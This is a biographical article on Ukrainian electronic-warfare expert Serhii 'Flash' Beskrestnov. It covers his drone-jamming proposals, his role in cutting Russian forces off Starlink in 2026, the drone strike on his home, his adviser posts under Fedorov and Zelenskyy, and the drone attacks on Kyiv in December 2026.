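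The proposal made good sense against the drones of the time. An FPV pilot sits several kilometres behind their own front line, and the drone has to cross to the other side. If the drone passes 500 metres from a jammer when it is 5 kilometres from its pilot, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger than the pilot's at equal power, and 10 times stronger even if the jammer has only a tenth of the pilot's power. Weak and therefore cheap jammers can work if there are enough of them. Oleksandr Yarmak, a drone battalion commander, told Ukrainska Pravda that Ukraine had 1,400 kilometres of airspace to cover. At one jammer per kilometre, a single line would need 1,400 jammers, plus a steady supply to replace those destroyed by Russian fire.

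Ukrainian drones had to cross the same line in the other direction, so units would have had to agree on frequencies to leave open or times to switch it off. The Russians could have looked for the same gaps. Officials may have had this problem in mind, but they gave no reasons in public.

Foreign governments were not rushing to build such defences either. DroneXL quotes Yaroslav Kalinin, a former Ukrainian intelligence officer who heads the electronic warfare company Infozahyst. Kalinin said that at a conference in Washington in December 2023, representatives of some Western defence companies could not recognise the basic radio signals of different drones. He had a commercial interest in making this complaint, because his company sells equipment that detects those signals.

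Two kinds of drone could defeat the line even if it worked perfectly. The first is the fibre-optic drone, which is unaffected by it. ISW reported in 2025 that Russian crews were already using these drones to knock out jammers before sending in ordinary FPV drones. The second uses autonomous targeting, software that recognises or follows a target without continuous human control. In the simplest version, the pilot selects a vehicle in the video while the link still works, and the software tracks that patch of the image and steers towards it. At 100 km/h a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and a jammer that cuts the link during that time is too late to stop it.

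More advanced software takes over earlier in the flight. According to ISW, the Russian Chernika-2 drone reportedly compares what its camera sees with stored images of the terrain and can navigate to a destination up to 100 kilometres away while Ukrainian forces jam its communications, though a person still chooses the destination beforehand. A drone that searched an area, selected a target and attacked it without human input would need no communications link at any stage, so jammers would not affect its control.

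Beskrestnov was referring to this last kind in May 2026, when he told UNITED24 Media that "the era of military artificial intelligence is beginning". He expected drones to fly autonomously, identify targets, decide when to attack and operate in coordinated swarms. These were mostly predictions, and he claimed only that some of the technologies were already appearing at the front, on both sides. ISW's account of Russian machine vision, from nine months earlier, supports that narrower claim. Beskrestnov named no drone or unit that had used the other capabilities.

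He also saw cost as a limit on defenders, saying that an army cannot give every vehicle a radar station and an AI-run laser weapon. Asked in the same interview how he would spend an unlimited budget, he chose anti-aircraft missiles and radar first, although the interviewer had also offered electronic warfare as an option. He called interceptor drones the most important breakthrough of the past year. Anti-aircraft missiles and radar are mainly used against larger threats than FPV drones, so they would not directly replace jammers protecting trenches, and he still listed electronic warfare among the necessary defences. But in 2024 he had wanted to line the front with jammers, and now he gave priority to weapons that physically destroy drones, which work whether or not the drones are controlled by radio.

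## Adviser to the defence minister and then to the president

On 25 January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, who had become defence minister earlier that month, announced on Facebook that Beskrestnov was now his adviser on defence technology. Petrenko reported the post that afternoon in *Ukrainian radio technology expert appointed as adviser to defence minister*.

### Duties and limits

The Ministry of Defence said his main task was to find "systemic solutions" to Russian strike and reconnaissance drones. He would also work on collecting and studying captured equipment, and judge new Ukrainian inventions by whether they worked in combat. Beskrestnov had done much of this as a volunteer, but he had depended on what soldiers chose to show him, whereas a ministry can arrange for wreckage to reach the right people.

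OBOZ.UA and UNITED24 Media probably also took their praise of him from the notice, in which case the praise originally came from the politician who appointed him.

Beskrestnov explained on Facebook why he had accepted the role. According to 112.ua's *What Sergei 'Flash' Beskrestnov's Appointment as Defense Advisor Means for Ukraine's Military*, which relied on a report by the news site TSN, he wrote that regular trips to the front had taught him about the army's problems. He thought Ukraine was catching up with Russia in many technologies rather than leading. He hoped military leaders would respond quickly to his proposals, but expected the system to resist change.

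An adviser can investigate a problem and take a proposal straight to the minister, but the job's main weakness is that it carries no power to sign a contract or give a unit an order. The minister's power is also limited, because the commander-in-chief and the General Staff run the fighting. If the generals disliked one of Beskrestnov's ideas, Fedorov would have to persuade them.

### Russian forces and Starlink

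Beskrestnov's first large task concerned Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In January, before his appointment, he had reported the first recorded case of a Russian BM-35 drone controlled through Starlink, according to Kyiv Post. A pilot using ordinary radio loses a drone once it passes below the horizon. A drone carrying a Starlink terminal communicates through a satellite overhead, so its pilot can be anywhere with an internet connection. The link is also hard to jam from the ground because the terminal's antenna picks up little from outside a narrow patch of sky.

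Russian troops used many more terminals on the ground. According to The Insider's *No connection*, the fullest account of the episode, they obtained the terminals through unofficial imports, with accounts in the names of people in third countries. Reconnaissance drones sent live video through Starlink to command posts, where officers used it to correct artillery fire and guide FPV drones. Commanders could also direct small groups of assault troops from one position to the next.

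From late 2025, the Russian drone unit Rubikon published videos of Starlink-controlled drones hitting targets 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front. On 27 January 2026, a reportedly Starlink-controlled drone struck a passenger train in Kharkiv region and killed six people.

### Who cut the connection

Fedorov announced on 29 January that his team had contacted SpaceX. Within two days the company had imposed a speed limit above which terminals lost their connection. Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use* put the limit at 75 km/h and The Insider at 90 km/h. Either limit would disconnect a fast strike drone but not a terminal in a dugout. Militarnyi's *Defense Ministry Adviser* reported that Beskrestnov called the restrictions temporary "emergency" measures and acknowledged that they had also affected Ukrainian users.

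On 2 February the Cabinet of Ministers adopted a resolution creating a whitelist of Starlink terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026). SpaceX would disconnect all unregistered terminals in Ukraine. Army communications officers entered their units' terminals in DELTA, a battlefield management system, while civilians had to register theirs at a public service centre with identity papers.

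BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) dates the cut-off to 1 February, but *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, gives 5 February. The BBC's date fits the speed limit, while OSW's fits the whitelist better because Fedorov confirmed the block on 5 February.

The Insider estimated that Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals and that only half had come through official channels, so to register them the ministry had to trace many that volunteers and soldiers had bought themselves. Beskrestnov urged soldiers to register, publicly explained the outages, and told Radio NV that the ministry sent SpaceX an updated list once a day. OSW described him as the adviser responsible for the issue and cited his assessment that Ukrainian forces had suffered no serious problems.

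This is good evidence that he helped to carry out the cut-off, but others made the decision. BBC News reported that Fedorov made the request, and Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky dismisses Defense Minister Fedorov, deepening turmoil in Ukraine's military leadership* credited Fedorov with persuading Musk. The Cabinet adopted the rule, and only SpaceX could disconnect the terminals. Beskrestnov may have recommended the whitelist in private, but neither he nor Fedorov is reported to have said so.

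### What the cut-off did

On 5 February Beskrestnov said that "none of the Russians' command-and-control channels are functioning" at the front, as quoted in NV's *Starlink shutdown exposed scale of Russian dependence on the system*. He listed FPV pilots, electronic warfare units and radio reconnaissance among those affected, and admitted that the extent of Russia's dependence on Starlink had surprised even the ministry. He called the Starlink shutdown a "catastrophe" for the Russians and said they had stopped assaults on many parts of the front.

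Russian sources confirmed that the disruption was serious. The war correspondent Alexander Sladkov wrote that control of the fighting had fallen back to its 2022 level, and another, Vladimir Romanov, said most command posts had no video. Both support the invasion and had no reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian success, so they are more convincing than the Russian defence officials who denied any effect.

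But "none" was an overstatement. Ukrainian soldiers told BBC News that the Russians opposite them had switched to radios and cables. These worked, though less well, and the radio traffic was easier to intercept. One drone operator thought the Russians had lost half their offensive capacity, but other soldiers noticed little change, and one said shelling continued "as before".

Assaults fell after 1 February, but perhaps only to their usual level. The Insider reported that Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 clashes that day and no more than 200 on any of the next seven days. The average for January and February was about 180 a day, so 1 February was exceptional.

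Ukraine also regained ground in the south that month, more than 200 square kilometres by one calculation and 49 by a more conservative one. It had moved large forces there beforehand, so the loss of Starlink probably explains only part of the gain.

The effect on long-range drones was clearer. Rubikon stopped posting videos of strikes deep behind the front. ISW also found that the block was disrupting the unit, according to Euromaidan Press' *SpaceX’s Starlink block is already disrupting Russia’s elite drone unit as predicted*. In May Rob Lee, an analyst at the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute, told the Kyiv Independent that the loss was "truly game changing" for both Russian command and long-range drones. Lee had three months of evidence by then, whereas Beskrestnov had made his sweeping claim on the day of the cut-off.

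Beskrestnov's account of the Russian substitutes was more careful. In a post that dev.ua's *The most problematic segment for them is the zero positions* summarised, he named three:

- Wi-Fi bridges, which pass a signal along a chain of antennas
- LTE, the technology of 4G mobile networks
- internet access through the Russian satellites Yamal and Express

He said none of them worked for the most forward positions or for drone crews on the move. On 9 February he reported that Russia had begun delivering its own satellite terminals to the front in large numbers.

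Other evidence supports his doubts about the satellites. Russian users quoted by The Insider complained that the Yamal dish was large and easy to spot, and that wind knocked it out of alignment. Yamal satellites also orbit at about 36,000 kilometres, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and come back down. If a drone sent video and received commands this way, even an instant reaction from the pilot would arrive about half a second late. At 150 km/h, the drone would have flown another 20 metres by then. Starlink satellites are only a few hundred kilometres up, so this delay is negligible for them.

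Some Russian units tried to get back onto Starlink by paying Ukrainians to register terminals for them. One Russian channel claimed 200 successes, far fewer than the 2,425 Russian-held terminals that InformNapalm, a Ukrainian volunteer group, said it had found by posing as a registration service.

### The strike of 20 April

Russia could still steer drones over long distances after losing Starlink. OSW reported in February that Russian forces were making more use of mesh networks, in which drones relay one another's signals. On the night of 20 April, a drone steered through such a network hit Beskrestnov's home and injured him.

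UNITED24 Media published his reconstruction of the attack in May. He said Russia had sent five jet-powered Shaheds, all under live remote control. Ukrainian forces shot down three, a fourth lost control and crashed about 70 metres away, and the fifth hit the house. After examining the wreckage, including cameras and modems, he estimated that the drones cost roughly $100,000 each, or $500,000 in total. He also said that a Telegram channel run by Shahed operators had admitted targeting him and then deleted the post, which he had saved.

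Yurii Ihnat, the Air Force spokesman, confirmed that the attackers had used a mesh network, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Real-Time Guided Drones Destroy Home of Ukrainian EW Expert “Flash,” Photos*. Beskrestnov's photographs show the burned house, but he is the only source for the number of drones, their cost and the deleted post. That first report mentioned two interceptions rather than three. Later examination of the wreckage might explain the difference.

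His account of a deliberate attack is still persuasive. An operator was watching through a camera, and Beskrestnov said no other attacks were recorded that day, so the drone is unlikely to have strayed from a larger raid.

### Fedorov's dismissal

Reports date Fedorov's removal to 14, 15 or 16 July because it happened in stages. On 14 July parliament accepted the prime minister's resignation, which under Ukrainian law brought down the whole cabinet. There was no separate vote on Fedorov (Aris, 2026, *Ukrainian parliament frustrates Zelenskiy’s defence ministry reshuffle*). On 15 July Zelenskyy told his party's lawmakers that he would not reappoint him, and Fedorov confirmed that evening that he was leaving. The new government took office on 16 July, the date the Associated Press used (Novikov, 2026, *Ukraine fights under an interim defense chief after Zelenskyy's contested government shake-up*).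 The most useful single date is 15 July, when Fedorov's departure became public.

According to a source cited in Meduza's *Zelensky pushes out Ukraine's defense minister after six months* (2026), Zelenskyy told lawmakers that he was removing Fedorov as defence minister because Fedorov and the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, saw the war differently and because Fedorov was not coordinating purchases with the General Staff. Other accounts also cited a dispute over mobilisation. Thousands of people protested in cities across Ukraine on 16 July, and the demonstrations continued the next day.

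Beskrestnov and his colleague Serhii Sternenko had already announced that they were no longer ministry advisers, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel. Zelenskyy then offered Beskrestnov a position in the new ministry, but he refused. "I am a member of Fedorov's team," he said, as quoted in *Fedorov ally declines new defense ministry position* (Ivanyshyn, 2026). He had come as Fedorov's personal adviser and felt that, "for moral reasons", he could not stay without him.

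On the same day, 17 July, he accepted a post as a non-staff adviser to the president on the development of defence technology, under Decree 621/2026. He said that only the enemy would benefit if he stood idle, that the post was "not about politics", and that he would go on helping Fedorov when he could.

There is an obvious tension between Beskrestnov's refusal to work at the ministry out of loyalty to Fedorov and his decision to work for the man who had removed him. Sternenko left without taking another post. Fedorov turned down a job as an adviser on defence technology and military reform, according to *How the dismissal of Ukraine’s popular defence minister backfired for Zelenskyy* (2026), published by Chatham House, a policy institute in London. Chatham House also argued that Zelenskyy tends to neutralise potential rivals by dismissing them or bringing them onto his side. That argument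 was not about Beskrestnov, who was not a rival, but appointing a well-known member of Fedorov's team on the second day of protests plainly suited the president.

Beskrestnov's choice is easier to defend on practical grounds. He had complained for years that officials ignored him, and the president could put his proposals to the armed forces, the ministries and the regions at once, though it was uncertain whether Zelenskyy would. Ukrainska Pravda's *After Yermak's resignation* (2026) counted six non-staff advisers in April, among them Chrystia Freeland, a former deputy prime minister of Canada. These advisers have no department or budget, so their influence depends on how often the president listens.

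Zelenskyy promised "maximum cooperation". By 22 July he had also replaced Syrskyi with Mykhailo Drapatyi, whom many saw as an ally of Fedorov. Fedorov, Beskrestnov's former minister, had clashed with Syrskyi, so the change may have helped Beskrestnov's prospects as much as the decree did.

### From the front-line cities to missile warnings

On 18 July, Beskrestnov said his first priority was to protect areas near the front, including Kharkiv, Sumy, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, from local air attacks, 24 Kanal reported. Fedorov's team had started this work but not finished it. Beskrestnov said some regions already had effective defences that others should copy.

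The task suited a presidential adviser better than a ministerial one because the defence minister does not control all the bodies involved. The work involved jamming, interceptor drones, mobile gun crews, sirens and shelters, which fall under the army, the National Guard and local authorities.

He now also commented publicly on foreign policy. In October, after reports that the United States might stop sharing intelligence, he explained that American data on preparations for ballistic missile launches gave civilians time to reach shelter. Dialog.ua's *Сергей "Флеш" назвал ключевую угрозу прекращения разведывательной помощи от США* (2026) ("Serhii 'Flash' names the key threat from an end to US intelligence aid") quoted him as saying that he did not believe, or did not want to believe, that Washington would withhold the intelligence. He did not claim inside knowledge.

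### Drones over Kyiv, December 2026

On 2 December Russia attacked Kyiv with drones throughout the day. Ihnat said Russia had launched about 36 drones resembling the Geran-5, a fast jet-powered type, most of them at the capital. That evening Beskrestnov wrote that two "domes" of electronic warfare protected the city, one against Shaheds using GPS and the other against those under radio control. He said the drones were therefore relying on autonomous guidance and hitting Kyiv practically at random.

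24 Kanal reported his longer explanation the next day. He said Ukraine had first blocked satellite navigation over Kyiv. Russia responded by controlling drones live by radio and hit bridges, warehouses and factories until Ukraine deployed a second kind of jamming. A drone that loses these signals stays in the air. It may circle in search of a signal, which gives air defence more time to shoot it down, or continue on instruments that need no outside signal. Some drones also carry Susanin, a new optical navigation system that is immune to radio jamming but, he said, still inaccurate.

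A drone with no usable signal or image estimates its position from its last known one, using a compass, an altimeter and other sensors. Small errors build up. A heading error of one degree puts the drone almost 900 metres off course after 50 kilometres. That may be enough to save a power station, but in a city the drone will probably hit something else.

Many readers concluded that jamming was sending drones into homes. Beskrestnov denied this on 3 December, saying that drones dived sharply near Kyiv to avoid radar and hit buildings because Russian programmers had misjudged the descent. Programming errors may well explain some of the crashes, but jamming could still contribute, a link he had made himself the evening before. Jamming can give a drone a poor estimate of its position, which can make it start its dive in the wrong place.

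Beskrestnov also made the stronger argument for jamming, that accurate drones would do more damage, but he made it angrily. KP.UA's *Дрони атакують "куди попало"* (2026) ("Drones attack 'at random'") reported that he called people who blamed air defence for falling debris "crazy" and asked whether they wanted every Shahed to reach its target. He also complained that people blamed him because he explained things while other officials kept quiet. The attacks had killed 13 people in two days, and a presidential adviser could hardly expect readers to treat his posts as those of a private blogger. Focus's headline had presented the first post as an explanation from Zelenskyy's side.

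He gave two reasons why Ukraine had not shot down more of the drones. They crossed the country at 5,000 to 8,000 metres, too high for some weapons, and then flew so low near Kyiv that firing at them over the city would endanger people below. According to 24 Kanal, he said most of the expensive foreign missiles could not reach the higher altitude, but KP.UA reported him saying this of only some of them. KP.UA's version is more plausible, because several Western systems in Ukrainian service can hit targets well above 8,000 metres.

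Beskrestnov said that Ukraine makes all its own electronic warfare equipment but imports every missile that is effective against Shaheds. Ukraine depends especially heavily on its partners to defend against the Geran-5, which he compared to a small cruise missile.
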